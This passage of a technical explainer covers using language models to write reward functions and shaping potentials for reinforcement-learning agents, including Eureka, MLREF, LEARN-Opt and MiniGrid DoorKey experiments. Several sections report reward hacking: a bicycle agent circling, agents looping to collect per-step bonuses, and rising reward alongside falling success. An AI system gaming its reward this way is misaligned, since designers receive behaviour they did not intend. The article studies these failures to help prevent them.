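# Large language models as sources of reward, initial values and auxiliary tasks for reinforcement-learning agents

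## What does a reinforcement-learning agent need that a language model might supply?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a rule chosen by the designer, called the reward function, gives it a number. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of these numbers. Programs trained this way play Atari games and board games at a high level, and some control robots. But an agent usually starts without prior knowledge, such as the fact that keys open doors.

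Language models, which are networks trained on very large amounts of text, hold that sort of everyday knowledge, and since about 2023 researchers have tried several methods of passing it on to the agent. These methods differ a lot in what happens when the language model is wrong.

### A key, a door and a goal

In DoorKey, a task in the widely used MiniGrid set of test environments, a wall divides a small grid of squares. The agent and a key start on one side, and a locked door leads to the other, where the goal square is. The official description, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, lists seven actions, two of which have no use here. The others include turning, stepping forward, picking up an object and toggling a door. The reward is up to 1 for success, less for slower runs, and 0 for failure. The version below gives a reward of 1 at the goal, regardless of how long the run takes, and 0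 everywhere else.

A state is everything that matters about the situation at one moment, such as where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor, gamma, once for every step it comes after the first. With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, and a Q-value is the return it can expect if it takes a particular action first.

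Suppose taking the key, opening the door and reaching the goal each take one step. Under the best policy, the state with the door open then has a value of 1, the state with the key in hand 0.9, and the start 0.81.

The agent doesn't know these values and has to estimate them. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

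In this formula, s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and the one based on the latest step, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap to close. If α = 0.5 and every entry in the table starts at 0, the entry for the last step rises to 0.5 the first time the agent reaches the goal. The entry for opening the door stays at 0, because the state behind the door still had value 0 when the agent opened it. On the second success, that entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The entry for the key stays at 0 until the third success, when it rises to about 0.10.

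### Why random exploration rarely finds the reward

All of that happens after the first success. Until then, every update is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so even a thousand failed episodes leave the table unchanged. Researchers call a reward sparse when it comes only on rare events. The agent has nothing to learn from until one of those events occurs, so it must first reach the goal by luck.

The chance of finding a reward by luck falls quickly as tasks get longer. One of the test environments in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) is DeepSea, a grid of adjustable size N with a treasure that can be reached only by a long run of correct moves. A uniformly random policy finds it with probability 2^−N per episode, so at N = 20 the agent needs about a million episodes. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives the same growth rate for the number of episodes needed with "dithering",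 the common practice of mixing random actions into otherwise greedy behaviour.

*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes DoorKey's particular difficulty. The pick-up action works only in the very few states where the agent stands in front of the key and faces it, and the action that opens the door works in only one state. In every other state, a random agent gets no hint that these actions matter.

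In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how severe this problem can be. They trained agents with PPO, a standard modern algorithm, for 3,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs. The agents ended with 99.8% success on a 5×5 grid but only 2.3% on the same task on an 8×8 grid. Adding rewards that a person had designed and tuned raised success on the larger grid to 100%. A general-purpose curiosity bonus, an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar states, achieved only 0.9% at the best of three settings. On this task, knowledge of which events matter helped far more than a general incentive to explore.

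### Adding reward without changing the task

Adding extra rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.27 each time the agent picks up the key, and the agent can put the key down again. Going to the goal now yields 0.27 + 0.81 = 1.08. Picking up and dropping the key forever yields 0.27 on every second step, or about 1.42 after discounting, so the best policy under the new reward never opens the door.

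An agent can gain high reward without doing what its designer intended, which is now called reward hacking. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes the best-known case, from Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998. They rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving towards its goal but forgot to penalise driving away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

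Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F to the task's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. They also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

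Give the start a potential of 0, holding the key 0.3, the open door 0.6 and the goal 0:

| Step | Task reward | Shaped reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0 | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27 | 0.270 |
| Open the door | 0 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.216 |
| Reach the goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.6 = 0.40 | 0.324 |

The last column adds up to 0.81, the same as the return without shaping, but the agent now gets a signal on its first useful step. It also no longer gains by picking up the key and putting it down again. Putting the key down gives a reward of −0.3, or −0.27 once discounted, which cancels the gain from picking it up.

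The proof, as Klassen presents it, is that shaping lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so whichever action was best stays best. The same subtraction applies to any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. A perfect potential would be the value function itself, so choosing a good potential amounts to guessing the values in advance. With potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the example, every correct step gives a shaped reward of exactly 0 and standing still gives an immediate negative reward, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead.

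The goal must have a potential of 0, even though it is the best place to be. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) explains why. Over an episode of N steps, shaping changes the return by γ^N Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), because all the other potentials cancel. The agent's actions don't affect the first state, but they do affect the last, so a non-zero potential there can change which actions the agent prefers. In the paper's counterexample, one exit gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, while the other gives no reward and has potential 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent learns to take the exit that gives no reward. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops removes the problem. This includes episodes that run out of time, since otherwise an agent in the key-and-door grid could be rewarded just for standing in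 the open doorway at the end.

The theorem concerns only which policy is best, and a finite training run may not find that policy. A misleading potential can slow the search badly. The potential's scale also matters. If the open door had a potential of 1.5, the agent would receive 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for reaching the goal, so its first success would look like a punishment. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep their potential below the goal reward for this reason. The guarantee also applies only when the designer adds to the task's reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that replacing the reward, as many systems with model-written rewards do, loses the guarantee unless someone explicitly links the new reward to the original task.

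### What a pre-trained model brings

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, usually with billions of parameters, that learns from text to predict which words are likely to come next. In doing so, it learns enough about the world to answer questions, follow instructions and write code. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images or video together with text, so it can describe a picture or judge which of two pictures is closer to a stated goal.

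Keys and doors appear often in text, so a language model trained on it can put the stages of the grid task in order (key, door, goal) without access to the grid. The potentials 0, 0.3 and 0.6 encode roughly this knowledge. The model cannot determine which square the key is on or what the seven actions do unless someone describes them.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how well an agent can perform using such knowledge alone. Jev is a pre-trained "decision model" that reads a text description and picks from a list of options, instead of writing out an answer as an ordinary language model would. With no training on the task, it solved the 8×8 DoorKey grid in all 50 test episodes. It still did so after the researchers removed hints about routes and distances, though its average route grew from 17.2 steps to 25.6. PPO's success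 rate of 2.3% isn't directly comparable, because Jev received the rules of the task, a structured description of the scene and a memory of what it had observed, while the PPO agents had to work all of this out from a grid of symbols and a very rare reward.

Even if a large model can play, one reason to train an agent is that querying the model at every step is slow and expensive. Müller and Kudenko call the best VLMs prohibitively expensive even for repeated use during training. A trained agent is a small network that acts by itself. Another reason is reliability on longer tasks, where Jev did much worse.

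### Where the knowledge can enter, and what a mistake does there

Two surveys from 2024 classify the early work on combining language models with reinforcement learning. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides 24 studies into three groups: those that use reinforcement learning to improve a language model, those that use a language model to help train an agent, and those in which the two plan together without training each other. It subdivides the second group by whether the model helps with the reward, the goal or the policy. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field by the model's role: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker or generator. Neither scheme has a separate branch for the agent's initial values. To judge how far the model's output can be trusted, it is more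 useful to sort by where that output enters the learning process, because this determines whether any later step can correct it.

An agent is most vulnerable to a language model's errors when the model supplies the reward, either by writing the reward function as code or by scoring the agent's behaviour. If the reward is wrong, the agent learns the wrong task, and more training makes it better at that wrong task. Müller and Kudenko had small VLMs compare pairs of images from simulated robot tasks and trained a scoring network on the answers. When they added the scores directly to the task's reward, the agent ended up with poor policies on three of the five tasks in their main comparison. When they used the same kind of scores as a potential, the agent learned faster than with the sparse reward on all five. In a further test on opening a door, they replaced the VLM with a labeller whose error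 rate they could set. The agents learned the task even when every label was wrong, though they started slowly.

Initial values leave more room for error. The model estimates how good each action is before training begins, and the agent starts from those estimates instead of zeros. Ma and colleagues point out that the Q-learning update adds a reward to a discounted value, so the differences between estimates must be meaningful. Ranking the open door above the key is not enough, because the update needs numbers such as 1 and 0.9. Experience can still correct inaccurate estimates. Grześ notes that Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values from any starting point, provided the learning rate shrinks appropriately.

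How quickly an agent corrects a wrong initial value depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the language model assigns a value of 0.8 to wandering aimlessly near the start and 0 to taking the key. Each time the agent wanders and receives no reward, the update lowers the estimate, first to 0.76, then to about 0.72; after 14 tries it has halved. Trying an overvalued action corrects its estimate, but the agent may hardly ever try an undervalued one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, warns that an agent may take exponentially long to find the goal if its initial values are below the true ones, whereas optimistic values in a deterministic world keep the time polynomial. The warning also applies to shaping potentials, because the two methods are equivalent for Q-learning.

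A model can also propose auxiliary tasks, which are extra goals or prediction problems that the agent trains on alongside the main one. In the grid, picking up the key and predicting whether the door is open would both be good choices. A useless task, such as visiting every corner, mostly wastes training time, but it can do more harm if it shares a network with the main task. As Cao and colleagues describe, tasks that share parameters can interfere with each other. The main reward still defines success unless someone adds the auxiliary task's reward to it, which is reward shaping and carries the same risk.

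Finally, the model can help an agent with a task it has never trained on, for instance by breaking a new instruction into steps the agent has already learned, or by choosing the actions itself. Researchers call this zero-shot use. The agent does not learn on the new task, so no reward corrects a bad suggestion, and the mistake directly affects behaviour. Jev's results on the longer MiniGrid tasks give an idea of the size of the problem. With the navigation hints, it succeeded in 96% of episodes in a four-room grid and in all episodes in a chain of four rooms, compared with 40% and 38% without them.

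## How does a language model write a reward function as code?

A reward function is usually a short piece of code that takes the state of a simulator and returns a number. If a language model writes that code, the model only has to run while someone is designing the reward. Scoring each step with the code then takes very little computation and doesn't require the model. People can also read the code.

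### From templates to free-form programs

The early systems gave the language model little freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, noticed that a language model can describe how a four-legged robot should stand up but can't produce the commands for its twelve joints, because its training text contains little of that kind. So they had the model specify a reward and left the joint movements to a separate controller. The reward is always a sum of ready-made terms:

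R(s, a) = − Σ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) )

Each rᵢ measures how far some quantity is from its target ψᵢ, nᵢ turns that gap into a nonnegative penalty, and wᵢ weights the penalty. For body height h, the gap is h − ψ. With a target of 0.5 metres and a weight of 2, a robot whose body is at 0.3 metres gets −2 × 0.2 = −0.4.

The language model first completes a template that describes the motion in ordinary sentences, with blanks for numbers and multiple-choice options. Given a second prompt, it then turns this description into function calls that set the reward's targets and weights. The system managed 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model wrote programs out of ready-made skills. Instead of learning, the robots used model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions in a simulator,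 begins to carry it out, and plans again at the next step.

With templates, a person has to write every reward term in advance. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead has GPT-4 write the reward function as a free-form program, then uses it to train agents by reinforcement learning. The prompt describes the environment as Python classes, which show the quantities the program may use, and lists some helpful mathematical functions. It can also include a worked example from a similar task. The system runs the code and returns any error message to the model for correction, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. This check does not catch programs that run without crashing but reward the wrong thing.

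A free-form program can reward different things at different stages, such as first approaching a cube and then lifting it. It can also handle objects that the templates could not. For example, one task is to push an office chair, which the simulator represents as a cloud of points, whereas the templates treat each object as a single point.

Agents trained on the generated rewards did about as well as, or better than, agents trained on expert-written ones on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks. Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards, which probably put the generated ones at a slight disadvantage. For the harder tasks, a person had to watch a video of the trained agent and describe what was wrong. The researchers wrote these comments themselves. On a task that involved stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero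 to almost 100%, but only when the first program was already fairly good.

### Eureka's search

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated this loop of training, feedback and revision. A script extracts the simulator code that defines the observations, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, general advice on writing rewards, and a description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible. The program it writes must return both the total reward and the value of each component.

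GPT-4 writes 16 such programs independently. Some crash, but even if each had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash is only 1 in 65,536. Each working program is then used in a separate PPO training run, because it is hard to tell from the code alone how well an agent will learn from it.

Eureka compares the trained agents using a fitness function, an independent measure of success that people must write beforehand. For the humanoid, fitness is forward speed. For a robot arm opening a cabinet, it is 1 if the door has opened past a set point and 0 otherwise. Eureka keeps the program whose agent achieved the highest fitness.

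A low fitness score doesn't show what to change, so Eureka also compiles a text summary called reward reflection. The summary lists the average value of each reward component at regular points during training, along with the fitness. The prompt includes advice on interpreting it, such as rescaling, rewriting or dropping a component that hardly changes. GPT-4 receives the highest-scoring program and its summary and writes 16 new versions. The search stops after five rounds, and Eureka repeats the whole procedure five times from scratch.

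One of the searches on the humanoid task shows how a revision works. In simplified form, the second round's program was:

```
speed   = exp(forward_velocity / 1)
posture = exp(torso_height / 1)
reward  = speed + posture
```

During training, the average of the speed component climbed from about 1 to 204, while posture stayed close to 3.3 throughout. GPT-4 concluded that posture had little influence and wrote this for the third round:

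```
speed   = exp(forward_velocity / 5)
posture = exp(torso_height / 10)
energy  = -exp(action_size / 5)
reward  = speed + posture + energy
```

At a speed of 5 metres per second and a torso height of 1.2 metres, the first program gives 148 for speed and 3.3 for posture. The second gives 2.7 and 1.1, so posture now counts for much more relative to speed. The new energy term penalises large movements. Fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37, but it's hard to say why, since the revision changed three things at once and each score came from a single training run.

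The summaries do seem to help when results are averaged over many searches. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness values, without the components, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. They also found that two rounds of 16 programs did better than a single round of 32, so for the same number of training runs, revising a good program helped more than writing more first attempts.

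### What Eureka achieved

Eureka became the standard baseline for later work. Ma and colleagues tested it on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and reported that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

The 83% corresponds to 24 of the 29 tasks. In their detailed results, the researchers report that Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of the 20 in the other, which also adds up to 24, so the 83% seems to include ties.

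The 52% rests on a normalised score:

score = (Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the fitness of an agent trained directly on the fitness function, and "human" is that of an agent trained on the expert's reward. An agent that does as well as the one trained on the expert's reward scores 1. If the human fitness is barely higher than the sparse fitness, the denominator is small and the score can become very large. One of Eureka's rewards for opening the cabinet scored 11.98. To stop such cases from dominating the average, the researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3. This is reasonable, but the 52% partly depends on these limits.

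Ma and colleagues used a Eureka reward to train a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. They first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting agent spun the pen many times in a row. Neither an agent with only the first stage of training nor one trained on spinning from the start completed a single turn.

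A reward that works in a simulator may fail on a physical robot, because friction, weight and motor strength are never quite the same. Engineers commonly address this with domain randomisation, which varies these properties during training so that the agent learns to handle a range of values. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a follow-up system called DrEureka improved transfer to real robots by having the language model choose these ranges as well as write the reward.

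### How fair is the comparison with human experts?

Eureka runs five searches per environment, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of 400 programs. Every program that executes gets its own training run, while the human reward gets no search in this comparison. According to the 2026 review, comparing only the final learning curves is unfair when a procedure trains many candidates and keeps the best, because this can hide a substantial amount of computation. Each Eureka search took up to a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, so all five could take up to five days on one machine.

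One reply is that the human rewards also came from a search, but nobody recorded it. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error. The human rewards also had an advantage because the benchmarks' designers had tuned the training settings to make them work. Eureka can also start from a human reward and improve it. On a task of pouring from a kettle with two hands, one round of revision raised success from 11% to 91%.

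These are good replies, but the main comparison still lacks an important control, a search for rewards that doesn't use a language model. Such a search could, for example, adjust the weights in the expert's program. Giving it 400 training runs as well would show how much of Eureka's advantage comes from GPT-4's knowledge and how much from trying many rewards.

Picking the highest-scoring reward can also overstate how good it is, because the score depends partly on luck in training. Suppose 16 rewards are equally good and agents trained on them succeed 50% of the time on average, but luck shifts each result by about 10 percentage points. The best of the 16 will then score about 68%. Ma and colleagues guard against this by training five new agents on the final reward and reporting their average score. A lucky training run during the search therefore doesn't directly inflate the result, but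 the published scores still use the best of the five searches.

New training runs also can't reveal a fault in the fitness function itself, because Eureka selects candidates by the same measure it reports. For the humanoid, that measure is speed alone. In a separate experiment, a person's comments on how to improve the humanoid's running replaced the automatic summary. Most of the 20 people who later compared videos preferred the resulting gait to that of the original Eureka agent, even though it was slower.

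In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran both Eureka and their own system, LEARN-Opt, ten times on each of five tasks. Their results give an idea of how much depends on picking the best of several searches. The table shows results for new training runs with random seeds that the search had not used. Lower is better for the first two measures, which are errors, and higher is better for the rest.

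| Task and measure | Simulator's own reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (squared angle error × 1,000) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hover at a point (distance) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged running (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid running (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
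| Open a cabinet (share of time open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average Eureka search did worse than the simulator's own reward on all five tasks, while the best of ten searches did better on four, sometimes by a small margin. This isn't a direct test of the 2023 results, because Cardenoso and Caarls used a small, cheap model, gpt-4.1-nano, and eight candidates per round instead of 16. They also chose the best search using the same scores the table reports, which somewhat inflates the best-of-ten results. Still, someone who can run only one search with a model like this will probably get a worse reward than a competent engineer would write.

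Cardenoso and Caarls distinguish between searching for a good agent and searching for a good reward function. Someone who needs only one working agent can keep the best one the search produced, even if its reward function would fail in other training runs, but a reward function meant for reuse has to work in repeated training runs.

### Making the search cheaper

Stopping training early on bad candidates reduces the total training needed. For example, training 16 candidates for a tenth of the usual time takes as much training as 1.6 full runs. ORSO, as the 2026 review describes it, fixes the total amount of training and keeps shifting it towards the rewards that look best so far. Stopping early risks dropping a reward that starts slowly but would give a good final result. The CARD system instead avoids retraining after every revision. Its evaluator can give the language model feedback on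 the code itself or on recorded behaviour, including whether the reward ranks better behaviour above worse.

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) describes a system that tries to identify which parts of a reward need work. The language model writes several versions of each component, and the system compares their text and meaning. A component whose versions differ a lot gets a high uncertainty score, and the model rewrites it first. The system then tunes the numbers in each component separately with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide which values to try next.

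Mo reports a normalised score of 5.62 on Eureka's nine single-robot tasks, compared with 2.66 for Eureka, and 65.6% success on the 20 two-handed tasks, compared with 55.3%. With the uncertainty scores, reaching a given performance took 20% fewer training iterations. But the paper doesn't name the language model or give the total number of candidates trained, so these gains could come from a stronger model or a longer search. The uncertainty score also measures only agreement, so a component looks certain if the model makes the same mistake in every version.

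*MLREF*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), is the best-documented of the newer searches. They argue that Eureka loses good ideas because it rewrites the whole program each time. MLREF instead keeps a pool of named components, such as one for speed and one for balance, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of some of them. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite individual components. Each component's weight combines the language model's assessment of the component with how closely its value tracked the agent's performance during training.

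In each round, MLREF produces three versions of the pool and trains an agent for each. It discards any version whose agent performs too far below the best result so far, and merges the components of the rest. If it discards all three, it goes back to the previous pool, so that one bad round can't undo earlier progress.

Liu and colleagues also tested these methods with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026. They ran MLREF, Eureka and RF-Agent, which explores possible rewards with a tree search, on 17 of Eureka's 29 tasks, giving each method 80 or 81 candidates per task. On the seven tasks they class as locomotion, MLREF had the highest average normalised score, at 3.29, compared with 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. It also had the highest average success rate on the ten manipulation tasks, at 71%, compared with 66% for Eureka and 65% for RF-Agent.

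The results for individual tasks look less decisive. Eureka had the best average on eight of the 17 tasks, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. Most of MLREF's lead over Eureka in locomotion must come from opening the cabinet, where MLREF succeeded 99.7% of the time and Eureka 39.7%. On the other six tasks, the two were either close or each led on some of those with larger gaps. The cabinet task also produced Eureka's score of 11.98, so it can easily dominate an average.

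Even with the newer model, the best method stacked two blocks only 31% of the time and closed an outward-opening door 42% of the time. Results also varied widely between training runs on the same reward. On the task of turning an object in a robot hand, MLREF's reward averaged 11.8 consecutive successes with a standard deviation of 9.7 over five runs. The results table omits expert-written rewards, so it doesn't show whether the gap between language models and human experts has changed since 2023.

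The choice of language model made a large difference to MLREF. When the older GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash, performance on three test tasks averaged 41% of the original, and the success rate for removing a bottle cap fell from 99% to 4%.

MLREF trains an agent on each candidate reward for 3,000 rounds of updates during the search, but trains the final agents for 20,000. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system, the search often chose rewards that scored well in the short runs but did worse in the long ones. This is another example of the selection problem, which limits how far any method can shorten its training runs.

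### Doing without a fitness function

All of these searches need a fitness function to choose between candidates, and for some tasks this function is nearly as hard to write as the reward. LEARN-Opt has the language model write it too. The user describes the robot and the goal in plain language and supplies no source code. The model writes a batch of rewards, and the system trains an agent on each and records its behaviour. The model also writes three independent evaluators, each with its own measure of success and method of ranking the agents. The reward that most evaluators prefer goes on to the next round.

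As the table above shows, the best of ten LEARN-Opt searches beat the simulator's own reward on four of five tasks, but the average search beat it on none. Cardenoso and Caarls used human-written measures of success to identify the best search, so a user without such a measure would have to choose among the ten results in some other way. Supplying a human-written measure during the search also improved results, raising the four-legged robot's average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and reducing the average distance in the hovering task from 0.75 to 0.46. LEARN-Opt shows that a language model can write usable measures of success, but human-written ones still worked better on these tasks.

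In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o breaks the task into subtasks and writes two functions in a single exchange, without any search. One function identifies the agent's current subtask from the state, and the other, Φ, returns a number for overall progress. The system uses Φ as a shaping potential, like the values of 0.3 for holding the key and 0.6 for the open door in the key-and-door grid, and adds a bonus for success.

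The agent also receives a short description of the current subtask, such as "grasp object", encoded as numbers. People still have to supply a test for success, but a yes-or-no test is often much easier to write than a graded measure of quality.

On two of the harder tasks, getting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, agents trained this way succeeded almost every time, while the baselines stayed below 15%. The baselines included Text2Reward but not Eureka. On seven tasks, Zhang and colleagues reused Text2Reward's published programs, which GPT-4 wrote in 2023, so part of the difference may come from the newer model.

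A more informative experiment used the same progress function directly as the reward. The agents' reward kept rising during training, while their success rate first rose and then fell. This can happen in the grid, where an agent that gets 0.6 for each step in the open doorway collects 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 if it stays there forever, compared with 1 for finishing the task. When the same number is used as a potential, the agent gets a small negative reward for each step it stands still.

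Grześ's result requires the potential to be 0 when an episode stops, but the published reward formula doesn't set it to 0. An agent that runs out of time close to success therefore keeps some of the reward for its progress. This may do little harm if Φ measures progress accurately, but if it doesn't, the agent can still gain by doing what GPT-4o mistook for progress.

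## How does reward code written by a language model fail, and can it be repaired?

Searches such as Eureka's discard bad reward programs without anyone having to diagnose them. Wang and colleagues looked for the faults. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write shaping code for nine MiniGrid tasks, including DoorKey, and four simulated control tasks. In two of the control tasks an arm reaches for a point, and in the other two a simple body runs or hops.

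The prompt described the task and the information the code could use, such as the agent's position, what it was carrying, and short messages about events like picking up the key. It also included instructions to keep the task's own reward and add one-off bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 for subgoals. Agents then trained with PPO, for 3,000 episodes on the grid tasks. The main results are the number of successes in the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten runs, each with a newly written reward program.

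In the simplest condition, the agent trains on the model's first reward program. In the revision condition, an agent first trains on that program in a 500-episode trial. If it succeeds less than 95% of the time, a few simple rules flag possible problems. For example, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning of reward hacking. The model then receives its old code, the trial results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and writes a new version. After at most three trials, a new agent trains from scratch on the revised program.

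### Two common mistakes

Wang and colleagues labelled 49 programs by hand. They judged that 23 rewarded the agent too much for ordinary steps and that 17 misread the environment or its interface. Only one had bonuses too small, and the other eight were mixed or had no clear fault. All 49 came from the logs of the revision procedure, so the counts don't show how common these mistakes are among model-written rewards in general.

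The researchers call the first mistake reward flooding. One program for the 8×8 DoorKey grid paid 0.02 for every step forward. That looks tiny next to the goal reward of 1, but it never stops. With γ at 0.99, an agent that moves forward on every step collects

0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

Reaching the goal ends the episode, so an agent right next to the goal would give up as much as 2 in future bonuses to get a reward of 1. Turning earns no bonus, so walking in a loop is worth less than 2, but it is still worth about 1.5 if the agent takes three steps forward for every turn, which is more than the goal reward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. A shaping potential would have prevented this, since its rewards cancel out over a loop.

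The prompt had asked for bonuses that the agent could collect only once, so the instruction alone wasn't enough. Another first attempt at DoorKey gave one-time rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 on every step while the agent held the key and the door was still closed. Holding the key forever is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. An agent that already knows the way to the goal does slightly better by opening the door, since it gets 0.25 and then nearly 1. But an agent that hasn't yet found the goal sees only that opening the door gives 0.25 and ends a stream of rewards worth 1. In its trial, the agent trained with this program reached 29% success.

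Misreadings of the interface included mixing up MiniGrid's action numbers and using information fields that don't exist. The prompt may have contributed to the action mix-ups, because it labelled actions 0 and 1 just "left" and "right", but in MiniGrid they turn the agent on the spot. A program that treats them as sideways moves could reward an agent for spinning.

Fields that the language model invents are easy to miss because the generated programs use a default value when a field is absent. For example, if a program adds a bonus when `info.get("has_key", False)` is true but the environment has no `has_key` field, the code runs without an error and never adds the bonus.

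### What revision achieved

The table gives success rates on the two tasks that Wang and colleagues studied most closely. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key in one room, unlock another room and pick up an object there.

| Reward | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Hand-written shaping | 100.0% | 29.2% |
| Model's first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
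| First attempt, with as many episodes as revision uses | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three first attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised, seeing only the trial's success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised, with a fixed list of common mistakes added | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised, with the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The first revision of the program that rewarded the agent for holding the key removed that bonus. The final version gives 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, and deducts 0.05 per step once the agent has stayed on one square for more than 60 steps. An agent trained on it reached 99% success. Wang and colleagues also credit new code that tracks how far the agent has moved across the grid, but in their published program this code only updates a record and never changes the reward. Much of the improvement may have come from removing the original key bonus.

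Revision gives the model another attempt, adds training episodes to the procedure and provides information about what might be wrong. The other rows of the table help to separate these effects. Extra training made no difference to first attempts on DoorKey, but on KeyCorridor it raised their score from 31.2% to 54.8%, so it accounts for a good part of the gap there.

Revising the code without useful feedback did not reliably help. When the model had only the trial's numbers and a request to write something better, the revised code reached 68.6% success on DoorKey, about ten points above the first attempts, but only 11.5% on KeyCorridor, about twenty points below them. A low success rate doesn't show which line of the code is at fault, so a model that guesses can easily remove a good part.

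Adding the list of common mistakes recovered most of the difference. The list is the same for every program and warns against giving bonuses on every step, confusing the action numbers and making bonuses too small. Adding the specific warnings to the list may also help, but ten runs were too few to tell. On DoorKey, nearly all of the gap between 87.6% and 97.6% comes from one run that ended at 1%, while the other nine averaged about 97%.

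If general advice accounts for most of the improvement, it could go into the first prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this in an October 2026 update to their paper, using Haiku 4.5 and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Once the first prompt contained the same information, the interface errors disappeared. None of the six comparisons between first attempts and revisions remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The effects varied by task and model, so revision may still be worthwhile in some cases. But the jump from 58.3% to 97.6% probably came largely from information that the original first prompt left out.

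With four calls to the same model and the same number of training episodes, a small Eureka-style search had higher average success than revision on both tasks where the researchers compared them.

The KeyCorridor figure of 86.7% deserves particular caution. Eight of the ten runs ended close to 100%, and the other two at 50% and 19%. In four sets of three to five reruns, the same standard procedure averaged 40%, 53%, 55% and 71%. Those averages centre on roughly what first attempts achieved with the same amount of training.

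### Luck in the code and luck in training

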